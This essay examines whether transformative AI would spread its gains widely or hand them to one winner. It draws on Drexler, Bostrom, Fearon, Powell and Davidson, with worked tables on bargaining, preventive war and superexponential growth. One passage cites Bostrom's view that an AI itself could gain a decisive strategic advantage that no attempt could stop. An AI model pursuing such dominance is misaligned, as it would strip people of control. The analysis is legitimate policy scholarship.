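# Transformative technology: shared gains or winner-take-all?

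## What would count as shared gains, and what as winner-take-all?

A transformative technology changes output and power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most writers now have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Earlier writers also discussed molecular nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. In principle, the same questions arise for any invention that lets people produce many times what they produce today.

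The argument over such technologies starts from two claims, which may both be true. One is that the technology would increase total wealth so much that almost everyone could live far better than now. The other is that whoever has it first may also be able to take most of that wealth, for instance by underselling every competitor or by building weapons nobody else can counter. Growth would make sharing easier, since even a small share of an enormous total is a large amount, but the holder would still have to choose to share, or other people would have to be strong enough to insist on it.

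Shared gains are an outcome in which nearly everyone ends up much better off than before, even if shares are unequal. Winner-take-all is an outcome in which one actor or a small group gets nearly all the new wealth or power and others cannot catch up. These are not exact opposites. To test for shared gains one compares people with their own past, and to test for winner-take-all one compares them with each other, so a single society can pass both tests. It can also fail both, if rivals waste the gains on fighting or preparing to fight. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *What is a Singleton?*

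### Absolute gains and relative shares

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which the poorer half of the population receives 20. A new technology then multiplies output by a hundred, while the poorer half's share falls from 20% to 2%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Income of the poorer half | 20 | 200 | 10 times |
| Income of the richer half | 80 | 9,800 | 122.5 times |
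| Ratio of richer half to poorer half | 4 to 1 | 49 to 1 | |

The change in a group's income is the growth of the total multiplied by the change in the group's share. If the economy grows 100-fold while the poorer half's share falls from 20% to 2%, the poorer half's income rises tenfold, since 100 × (2 ÷ 20) = 10. The poorer half would break even at a share of 0.2%. If the economy had only doubled, the same fall in share would have cut the poorer half's income to a fifth of what it was. So a loss of share that would be disastrous at ordinary rates of growth can accompany a large rise in living standards if growth is large enough.

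Whether this example counts as shared gains or concentration depends on what one cares about. Someone who cares about food, housing and medicine will say the gains are shared, because people who lived on $10,000 a year now live on $100,000. Someone who cares about standing and influence will point out that the poorer half received 180 of the 9,900 new units, less than 2%, and that the richer half now has 49 times its resources, up from four times. A small change makes the example fit both definitions. If the population is 100 people and one member of the richer half takes 9,000 of the 10,000 units, or 90%, the other 99 can still be about ten times richer than they were.

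Part of the disagreement concerns positional goods, whose value or availability to a person depends on how that person ranks against others. Houses on a particular seafront are an example. If nobody can build more of them, and each half of the population keeps spending the same fraction of its income on them, the price rises a hundredfold along with total income. The poorer half has ten times the money but can afford only a tenth as many houses, so its share of the seafront falls from a fifth to a fiftieth. Lawsuits and election campaigns are partly similar, because success often depends on outspending the other side.

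Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. This test avoids comparisons between people, but it is a poor substitute for shared gains. It is too lenient because a change would pass even if one person received all the new output and everyone else gained nothing. It is also too strict because a single loser disqualifies a change, and a technology on this scale will surely destroy someone's livelihood. Even the tenfold rise in the example is a total for half the population, and some people in that half may have lost their livelihoods.

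Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote an early book on nanotechnology, uses a less strict standard in his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than today, almost no one is worse off, and a wide range of today's actors would strongly prefer it. This is close to shared gains. Drexler accepts that people value relative status, but holds that everyone can have a high standard of living even if wealth is very unequal. He says his argument leaves aside the deep disruption that any such technology would bring.

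### Wealth and power

Wealth is a claim on goods and services. Power is the ability to get one's way when other people object, and it includes the ability to take their wealth. The 99 people in the example may be rich, but if the hundredth controls the police and the army, they stay rich only as long as he permits it. Drexler treats the desire for power over others as a harder problem than status. He answers that a stable defence is possible even between very unequal parties, so one party's resources need not threaten another's safety. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and he calls for further work on it.

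Who benefits can also vary when power is completely concentrated. Bostrom's 2005 note introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose inhabitants choose its goals through elected representatives. Bostrom thought a singleton set up in advance might distribute the benefits of a new technology more fairly than a world in which one state, elite group or individual got a decisive lead and used it to appropriate enormous resources.

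The danger is that nothing could remedy a bad outcome. Bostrom observed that when an ordinary state turns bad, its competitors may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and better ideas may come in from abroad. None of that can happen if nothing exists outside the state. This is why the definition of winner-take-all includes the condition that others cannot catch up. A company that earns huge profits for ten years and then loses its market to imitators does not meet that condition.

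### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead that others cannot reverse is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. An actor has this advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a government, a company, or the machine itself. Bostrom wrote that once an AI has such an advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail.

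The term describes what the holder is able to do. Bostrom treated it as a separate question whether the holder would use the advantage to set up a singleton. The definition also doesn't require force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country might reach the same position through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norm.

Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, explains Bostrom's reasoning that the importance of a lead depends on how much capability it represents. Leading projects of the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a technology improves by 3% a year, a six-month lead amounts to about 1.5%. If its capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader's technology 64 times as capable as its nearest rival's. Bostrom's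 case for a single winner therefore depends heavily on a very fast final stage of development. It also depends on how easily ideas leak and on whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to the same post, thought that the burden of proof lay with Bostrom. New technologies usually spread as others copy, buy or adapt them. A small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world put together, and it normally earns more by selling its invention than by hiding it. Grace gives the example of writing, whose lone inventor could have mistaken it for a route to power but would have done better not to hoard it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable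 but unlikely.

One commenter replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies, which make up a much smaller part of the economy. Christiano answered that this assumes an AI better suited to war than to production, and that a firm which came to dominate the economy would more likely have its assets confiscated. His objection is strong against a small team but much weaker against a large state, because the multiple needed shrinks in proportion to the starting budget. A project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, while a country that already produced a quarter of the world's output would need to become only three times as productive to match the rest of the world.

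### People, companies and states

Gains can concentrate among the people within a country, among companies, or among states, and concentration at one level is a poor guide to the other two. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to produce 90% of the world's output and divided it equally among its citizens, they would all have the same income, but it would be about 170 times that of the average person abroad. Conversely, two great powers might stay level with each other while a few families in each own all the machines, and most people in both countries might gain nothing.

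If several firms in one country compete fiercely, none of them may earn much, yet their country could still pull ahead of every other. A single firm's product could also run the whole economy without the firm ruling anyone. Grace describes a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. In a sense that company's AI has taken over the world, but the separate copies act on behalf of much of society. She also notes that the group working on a project and the group controlling it can differ greatly in size. She says the United States could perhaps have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but any small group inside the project would have found this hard.

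The levels can also work against each other. A firm with a valuable technology wants to sell it abroad, and those sales raise its country's income but also help foreign buyers catch up. A government that cared more about its share of world output than about its citizens' income would therefore block the sales and accept being poorer for a time. Forethought considers this choice unattractive to a country with competing businesses and liberal values, but more likely if a small group first seized the government in a coup. In that case, concentration among people would lead to concentration among states.

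### Both outcomes have advocates

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the AI industry to slow down. When reporters asked US President Donald Trump the next day whether it should, he answered that the United States was leading China and that, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He repeated the phrase in capital letters on social media on 14 September, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026).

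The slogan is a claim about states, and it does not specify who inside the United States would receive the winnings or what winning consists of. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) had already contrasted the AI competition with the race to put a man on the Moon, which had a goal everybody could recognize. Taken literally, Trump's sentence requires something like a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead that China could later close would not settle who had won. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that experts put the U.S. lead in AI models at a few months at the start of the year, though the United States was much further ahead in the quality and number of its AI chips. A gap of a few months is ordinary by historical standards, and it would become decisive only under the very fast progress that Bostrom described.

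In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth quotes the same slogan and proposes that the two powers see themselves as players in a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters who work together can bring down a stag, which will feed both for a long time. If one deserts, he gets only a rabbit and his partner gets nothing. Kluth's stag is the cure of diseases and the other benefits that AI could bring. The comparison shows why cooperation could suit both sides, but it leaves out the concern of those who fear a single winner, because neither hunter can use the meat to overpower the other.

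Drexler hopes that the prospect of vastly larger total gains will change what rivals want. He argues that they would have much less reason to fight over their shares and more reason to avoid a conflict in which they could lose everything, but only if they understand the prospect before the technology arrives.

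## Would a much larger total make rivals prefer a fair split?

Drexler's case depends on how much a bigger share is worth to someone who is about to become enormously rich anyway. It does not require either rival to care about the other. He presented it in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and reworked it in a 2024 essay of the same name.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Both versions begin with two parties, A and B, who divide a fixed stock of resources. If the total is 1 and each party starts with half, A can rise to 0.6 only if B falls to 0.4. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

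If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5, both parties can gain, since a fair split gives each of them 0.75. But if A takes 90% of the new total, it gets 1.35 and B gets 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. Drexler accepts that at this scale A has a strong reason to try to take that share and B has a strong reason to resist.

If two parties start with equal halves of a total of 1 and the total grows a thousandfold, a party that takes 90% has 900 and leaves the other 100, which is 200 times what the other had before. The other party breaks even at a fivefold expansion, when the remaining tenth equals its original half. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for world economic growth, a 50% expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold expansion about 200. Growth on this scale is not new over long periods, but it would be new for people to face a thousandfold expansion within the period they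 are planning for.

Drexler then asks how much the parties would value these amounts. He assumes that utility, the value someone puts on an outcome, rises with the logarithm of resources. Every doubling then adds the same utility, so a move from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as a move from $100 million to $200 million. With natural logarithms, when a fair half is 1.5, it raises A's utility by 0.41 and a 90% share raises it by 0.99, so a successful grab more than doubles A's gain. When a fair half is 1,000, the gains are 6.9 and 7.5, so the grab adds less than a tenth.

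Finally, Drexler argues that trying to take nearly everything will provoke opposition and may end in a conflict that destroys the gains or much else. Since success would add little and failure could do great harm, he concludes that each party does best to aim for a division that the others will see as reasonably fair.

### When a grab pays

Drexler gives no probabilities, but a simple case supplies them. Suppose that A can accept a fair half of the new total T or try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, A falls back to its starting holding of 0.5. Measured from that starting point, a fair split is worth ln T, a successful grab is worth ln T + ln 1.8, and a failed grab is worth nothing. If q is the chance of failure, the grab pays when

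(1 − q) × (ln T + ln 1.8) > ln T, or q < ln 1.8 ÷ (ln T + ln 1.8).

The table gives this break-even chance of failure for several totals. The last column repeats the calculation with linear utility, where each extra unit is worth as much as the one before.

| New total | Fair half | 90% share | Left for the other party | Grab pays if risk of failure is below (log) | Grab pays if risk of failure is below (linear) |
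|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 100 | 8% | 44% |

With log utility, A would gamble at worse than even odds if the total grew by half, but would need to be at least 92% sure of winning if it grew a thousandfold.

As the total grows, A would forfeit more by failing, but under log utility the extra share is worth the same. The gap in utility between a 50% share and a 90% share is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 or a million. Drexler observes in a note to the essay that most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a huge windfall, although log utility treats the two as equal. If he is right, real people would need even better odds than the table suggests.

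The argument therefore depends on what happens to a party that tries to grab everything and fails. Suppose the winner lets a defeated A keep a tenth of the new total. The break-even risk is then 27% at every total, so further growth does nothing to deter A. Growth deters a grab only if failure would shut A out of the gains, because the conflict destroys them or the other side refuses to share. Losing existing wealth matters much less when the new total is large. If a failed grab also cost A nine-tenths of its original holding, the break-even risk would fall from 59% to 18% at 1.5 times the resources, but only from 8% to 6% at 1,000 times.

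### Actors who would still want more

The argument fails most clearly for an actor with linear utility. The break-even risk levels off at 44%, so such an actor would accept close to even odds however large the prize. Few people value their own consumption linearly, but a government might value military strength that way, and so might a movement that wants to spread its creed as far as its resources allow.

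Drexler replies that some desires can be fully satisfied. If A can use only 100 units, a fair half of 1,000 already gives it everything it wants, so no odds of winning would justify trying to take the whole. He adds that a growing share of what people want is information, which one person can use without depriving anyone else. Both replies are sound for ordinary consumers, but they are less reassuring about the people who would make the decision, because those who fight hardest to control a transformative technology may well have aims with no natural limit.

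No amount of growth makes a fair half more attractive to an actor who cares only about status, meaning its share of the total. In the talk, Drexler suggested that new wealth could leave everyone's rank unchanged. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the global poor would stay at the bottom and have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy people who fear losing their place, but it offers nothing to someone who wants to rise, and it cannot satisfy two great powers that both want to be first.

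Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others is the harder case. An actor who wants to rule would object to a fair split because well-supplied neighbours can refuse to obey. Greater wealth cannot persuade such an actor to give up this aim. Other people can only make it unachievable by being too well defended to be ruled.

### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler himself states one condition, that the decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice about a very large expansion. A series of small choices would not have the same result. A thousandfold expansion equals about seventeen successive expansions of 50%. If A looks only one step ahead, and would lose only that step's growth if a grab failed, its threshold is 59% every time and never falls to 8%.

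New technologies usually arrive in this piecemeal way. Companies release products and governments set budgets one at a time, and each decision affects a small part of the whole. The people involved may find it sensible to seize a small advantage each time. Drexler's argument works only if leaders look past the next step and see the entire expansion while they can still change course.

Drexler does not expect rivals to prefer a fair split soon. In his 2018 talk, he said that serious policy discussion had no room for the prospect of such large gains, and he proposed that experts from rival countries draft agreements in unofficial talks. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) predicts that governments will go on competing for the time being, but argues that leaders can turn to good alternatives once events have discredited the old policies, if analysts have prepared them. Drexler's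 *Coercive Cooperation* lists the obstacles: institutional inertia, expectations formed by thousands of years of conflict between states, and failure to recognise options without precedent.

### Fear for security

A state that does not want to dominate anyone may still arm itself, and its neighbours may think it is preparing to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A thousandfold rise in income does not remove it, because a rich country that loses a war can lose everything. Drexler concedes this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

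Drexler's answer is defensive stability, in which each side's defences are so strong that an attack would be pointless. With AI-run design and manufacturing, he argues, states could agree to build enormous quantities of defensive equipment and very little offensive equipment, and use inspections to confirm that the other side was keeping to the plan. Even if a single interceptor were no better than a single missile, a thousand interceptors for each missile might be enough. Drexler therefore considers it misleading to ask, as writers on this subject usually do, whether a given technology favours attack or defence, because the question assumes that states will build both kinds of system on a similar scale.

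Such a system would make Drexler's case for a fair split much stronger, but reaching it would be difficult. Factories that can produce defences at great speed can presumably produce weapons too, and a state that finished its shield before its rival could attack without fear of retaliation. Drexler therefore specifies that deployment must be coordinated and verified. Defensive stability would then depend on rivals first making a bargain, so it cannot by itself explain how they would come to trust one another enough to make one.

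Drexler's second reply, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, needs no new equipment. He argues that uncertainty about AI is persistent. Nobody can be sure how fast the technology will advance, what weapons a rival is developing, or how a war with AI on both sides would end. If a grab is worthwhile only for an actor at least 92% sure of success, these doubts should be enough to prevent it. But the decision depends on the actor's own estimate, and leaders have often gone to war overconfident.

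### Why a bargain that suits both sides can fail

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from a puzzle that applies to any fight over how to divide something. War is costly, so both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to the result the war would bring. Fearon, a political scientist, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thought both important in practice.

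In Fearon's example, two players must agree on how to divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. In general, if A would win with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the stake, both prefer any agreement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range.

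In the model, a larger total can help or do harm, and a bigger prize alone makes peace more fragile. If the stake rises to $100,000 while the cost of fighting stays at $20, the range of splits that both players prefer to fighting is still $40 wide, from $49,980 to $50,020, provided they do not mind risk. A tiny disagreement about who would win is then enough to eliminate that range.

Risk aversion reverses the result. Fearon points out that players who dislike gambling will prefer some agreements to war even if war costs nothing. Suppose each player has log utility and $50 in savings that war can't take. To avoid a costless, even-odds fight over $100, each would accept as little as about $37. If the prize were $100,000, each would accept as little as about $2,200, or 2% of it. The range of acceptable divisions widens from 37–63% to roughly 2–98%. This is Drexler's argument in Fearon's terms,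 and it supports Drexler, because people who value wealth as he assumes would prefer almost any split of a huge prize to fighting over it.

The rivals must still agree on a split, and Fearon gives two main reasons why they may not. One is that each state has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate or conceal it. If both players in the $100 example are sure of victory, each values war at $80 and no division can satisfy them both. Telling the truth may not help. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely announced that it was stronger, and Japan might have lost its advantage if it had explained how it planned to win.

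This complicates Drexler's appeal to uncertainty. Both sides have reason to be careful when they are ignorant of the same things, but if each has its own secrets, both may be confident at the same time. Secret AI projects would produce this second kind of uncertainty, as well as the ordinary uncertainty about how research will turn out.

### How an expected shift in power undoes a fair split

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain suits both sides now, but one of them could later profit by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it. He compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. The usual remedy is for each player to cooperate as long as the other does, but it fails here because a player who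 has been killed can't retaliate. Kluth's comparison of AI rivals to partners in a stag hunt is much more hopeful, and Fearon thought that two states in a true stag hunt could solve their problem by talking.

A commitment problem can also arise if one side expects to become stronger, even without any advantage in striking first. Suppose two states have $100 to divide this year and, thanks to a new technology, $100,000 next year. They are equally strong today, but by next year the leading state will have a 90% chance of winning a war. A war destroys a fifth of everything still to be divided, and the winner takes the rest. Neither state minds risk.

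If the follower attacks now, it has an even chance of winning 80% of $100,100, which is worth $40,040. If it waits, a war next year will be worth only a tenth of $80,000 to it. The leader can therefore offer it $8,000 next year and keep $92,000, and the follower will have to accept. The leader could make waiting more attractive by handing over this year's entire $100, but that raises the follower's total only to $8,100. The leader has nothing else to give now because the rest of the money does not exist yet.

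The leader can promise to split both years' totals equally. Each state would then receive $50,050, which both would prefer to war. But next year the leader could gain $42,000 by breaking its promise, and the follower knows this. So the follower attacks, and each side can expect $40,040 instead of $50,050.

In this example, growth makes the problem impossible to solve. If next year's total were also $100, an attack would be worth $80 to the follower, while waiting could bring it as much as $108, and the leader could buy peace with about $72 of this year's money. The larger the future total is relative to the present one, the less a rising state can pay in advance and the more its rival must trust it to pay later.

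A more generous leader does not change the result much. If it gave up half of the $20,000 that next year's peace would save, the follower would receive $18,000, still less than half of what an attack is worth. Log utility doesn't make the follower prefer waiting either. Suppose each state has $10 that no war can take, and the follower can safely save this year's $100 if the leader hands it over. To the follower, an immediate attack is then worth the same as a certain $895, and waiting the same as a certain $213. A follower that dislikes risk is easy to exploit later, because it will accept very little rather than fight at bad odds. Risk aversion widened the bargaining range between equals, but it gives a weak state no protection once the balance has shifted.

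Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods with the same stake in each, so most of the value lies in the future there as well. The leader's chance of winning rises from p1 to p2 after the first period. The follower attacks at once if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²,

where cB is the follower's cost of war and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose a state weights each year at 90% of the year before, and a war would cost it five times the whole yearly stake. It will still attack if it expects the leader's chance of victory to rise from 50% to more than about 61%.

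The follower in this model attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even though it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the war over Kuwait as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the region's oil would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil.

Political scientist Robert Powell generalised the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He found that preventive wars, first strikes, and disputes over assets that bring future bargaining power share a mechanism, in which power can shift so far and so fast that the stronger side cannot compensate the weaker in time. Powell also doubted that wars happen because some prizes are impossible to divide. Rivals could hold a lottery for such a prize, as Mafia bosses did for building contracts in one of Fearon's examples,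 but the loser would have to honour the result.

Many resources can be used to take more, which Drexler's two-party model leaves out by treating resources as things to enjoy. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in 1939, partly because it believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed. A share of the world's AI data centres would be a similar asset, since its holder could use it to build a lead. Fearon argues that such bargaining leads to war only if the smallest feasible transfer changes the military odds abruptly. When the parties can hand over the asset in small pieces, they can usually adjust the terms as they go.

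Historical evidence supports the mechanism better as a contributing cause than as a complete explanation. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nothing could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. But Fearon does not claim that this logic alone produced the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and fear of its future strength made them more willing to risk that it would not.

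*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Drexler also acknowledges, in a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, that if one power became confident of a decisive lead, an adversary might see an existential threat and strike first. He argues that a huge prize reduces the desire to grab, whereas in Fearon's and Powell's accounts, a huge future prize that one side will be better placed to take gives the other side a reason to act before it is too late. Both effects can occur together, and the second is likely to be stronger when one state expects to fall far behind.

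### What verification and AI-assisted agreements might change

AI might make such bargains easier to reach. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches for near-term tools, suggests that AI systems could work through the huge amounts of data in negotiations among many parties. If the systems were secure enough, states could also show them sensitive information without fear of leaks. With such a system, Japan in 1904 could have had its army and war plans examined while Russia was told only how strong Japan was. Russia would have had to trust the system instead of Japan's word.

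Drexler calls arrangements of this kind structured transparency. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists some methods: automatic redaction, filters on the questions inspectors may ask, time-limited access, and permissions that several parties must grant together. The purpose is to reveal a threat without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

These tools work well for the problem of private information but do less for commitment problems, because the two states in the example above already know everything about each other. If an inspector reports next year that the leader has broken its promise, the report will only confirm what the follower expected, and the follower will be unable to do anything about it. Inspection is useful if it detects a breach while the follower is still strong enough to respond, so its value depends on how quickly a hidden programme could change the balance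 of power. A state that distrusts inspection might threaten to sabotage its rival's projects, but then peace depends on deterrence.

Fearon's remedy is to limit the shift in power. A rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength or restraining their growth. He interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. Under that practice, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. In the example, if the leader gave the follower the same technology at the start, the two would remain equally strong next year. The follower could then count on at least $40,000, and the leader could make up the small remaining difference out of this year's $100. By the same reasoning, a share in the technology protects a rival better than a promise of future profits from it, which is reliable only to the extent that it can be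 enforced.

The leader may not want to give its advantage away, so the timing of an agreement matters. While neither state knows which of them will lead, each faces an even chance of ending up with $92,000 or $8,000. For an actor with log utility, that gamble is worth about as much as a certain $27,000, so both would gladly sign a binding agreement that gave them $50,000 each. Once the leader is known, it can expect $92,000 without an agreement, provided the follower does not attack first, so it has much less reason to sign. The uncertainty Drexler describes is therefore most useful for reaching an agreement before that point. But he expects governments to change course "late in the game, but before a crisis", by which time they may have a fairly good idea of who is ahead.

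## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

A leading state might not need to break a bargain or attack anyone if its economy grew much faster than all the others. In an August 2025 essay, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output. He called his conclusions tentative, and he set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that country.

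### Why faster growth could widen a lead

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year, and output has doubled about every 30 years. The United States produces about eight times as much as the United Kingdom. If both grow at 2% a year for a century, each becomes about seven times larger, and the ratio is still eight to one.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which it could spend on still more of them. Growth would become superexponential, with a percentage rate that itself rises over time. He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

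Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The table shows two countries that neither trade nor copy each other, with k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

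| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 98% |

The follower is on the same path as the leader, 50 years behind. It would reach the leader's starting output of 2 in year 50. By then the leader's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe an economy only until it nears some physical limit. If no country's output could exceed 100, the leader would reach that ceiling in year 49 and the follower in year 99, and they would end up equal. The leader's head start gives it an overwhelming share of output only while growth is very fast.

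Davidson gives an example in which the leader's economy is 50% larger and both countries grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks.

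### How much acceleration economists expect

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much, as Davidson acknowledges. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. At that rate output doubles every 20 years, and a 14-year head start would leave the leader about 60% larger than the follower instead of 50%.

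On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but still expected fairly normal growth because businesses take time to adopt new technology, the working population is growing slowly, and infrastructure may cause delays. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreements about the long run came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive.

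*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects published estimates of how much AI will add to output. Most cover about ten years, and they range from about 1% to 45%. Even the highest amounts to less than four percentage points of extra growth a year. But these estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. The paper separately discusses a 2001 model by economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and growth rises to 45% a year. At that rate, output would double in less than two years, as fast as Davidson's argument requires.

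Forecasts of annual growth for an economy with extremely capable machines range from 3.5% to 45%. We can't use past data to choose between them, because no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workers. In a 2024 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Davidson's argument therefore starts from a premise that is disputed but that other researchers take seriously.

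### Trade blocs

Countries trade, so growth in each depends partly on what the others produce. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the other three-quarters while they traded among themselves, they would have three times its output and, by Davidson's equation, three times its growth rate, so the American share would shrink towards zero. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States could reach half by demanding favourable terms of trade, because without a deal it would fall behind.

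Davidson sees two ways to reach a majority of world output. The AI leader's share might jump, as Britain's did from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 72% of the total. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two-thirds. Alternatively, allies could pool their output. Davidson counts 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left.

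A bare majority also gives the leader very little advantage at first. If the leader and the rest of the world do not trade, the leader's starting share of the world economy alone determines, in Davidson's equation, how much that economy must grow before the leader has 90% of it.

| Leader's starting share | World output when the leader reaches 90%, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 51% | 111 times |
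| 60% | 11 times |
| 67% | 6 times |
| 73% | 4 times |

A bloc that started with 50.5% of world output would have to wait for more than a 200-fold expansion. Its members would have to stay together throughout and keep outsiders from joining their trade, while the outsiders kept offering them reasons to leave. The argument is much stronger for a leader that already has two-thirds of output than for one that has just passed half.

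### Goods that no country makes alone

A single figure for output doesn't show that an economy needs thousands of different products, and that no country makes all of them. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures many of the chips. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what these firms know before it could expand its own chip production.

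Davidson replies that the cost might be short-lived. Suppose the United States already produced more than half of world output, then stopped trading, and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of the total, and if economies were doubling every year or faster, its output would soon recover. Its trading partners would know this, so they might accept terms that allowed it to pull ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

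A country that produces most of the world's output could break with the rest and keep its majority only if the break hurt both sides about equally. Suppose the United States began with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. If US output fell to a third and the rest of the world's halved, each would have 20, and the United States would no longer have a majority. The side with fewer irreplaceable suppliers would suffer more, and the firms that AI hardware depends on are spread over several continents.

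### Copying the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that a leader has to make for itself. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per problem. The announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. A company that sells access to its AI also lets foreign rivals train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and a country that can buy a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

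The leader's own businesses would do the most to spread the technology abroad. AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers in how to use existing German machines to build advanced robots, which could then build the next generation in Germany. Germany would also learn something about the technology from each sale, without paying extra for it. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban these sales or tax them heavily.

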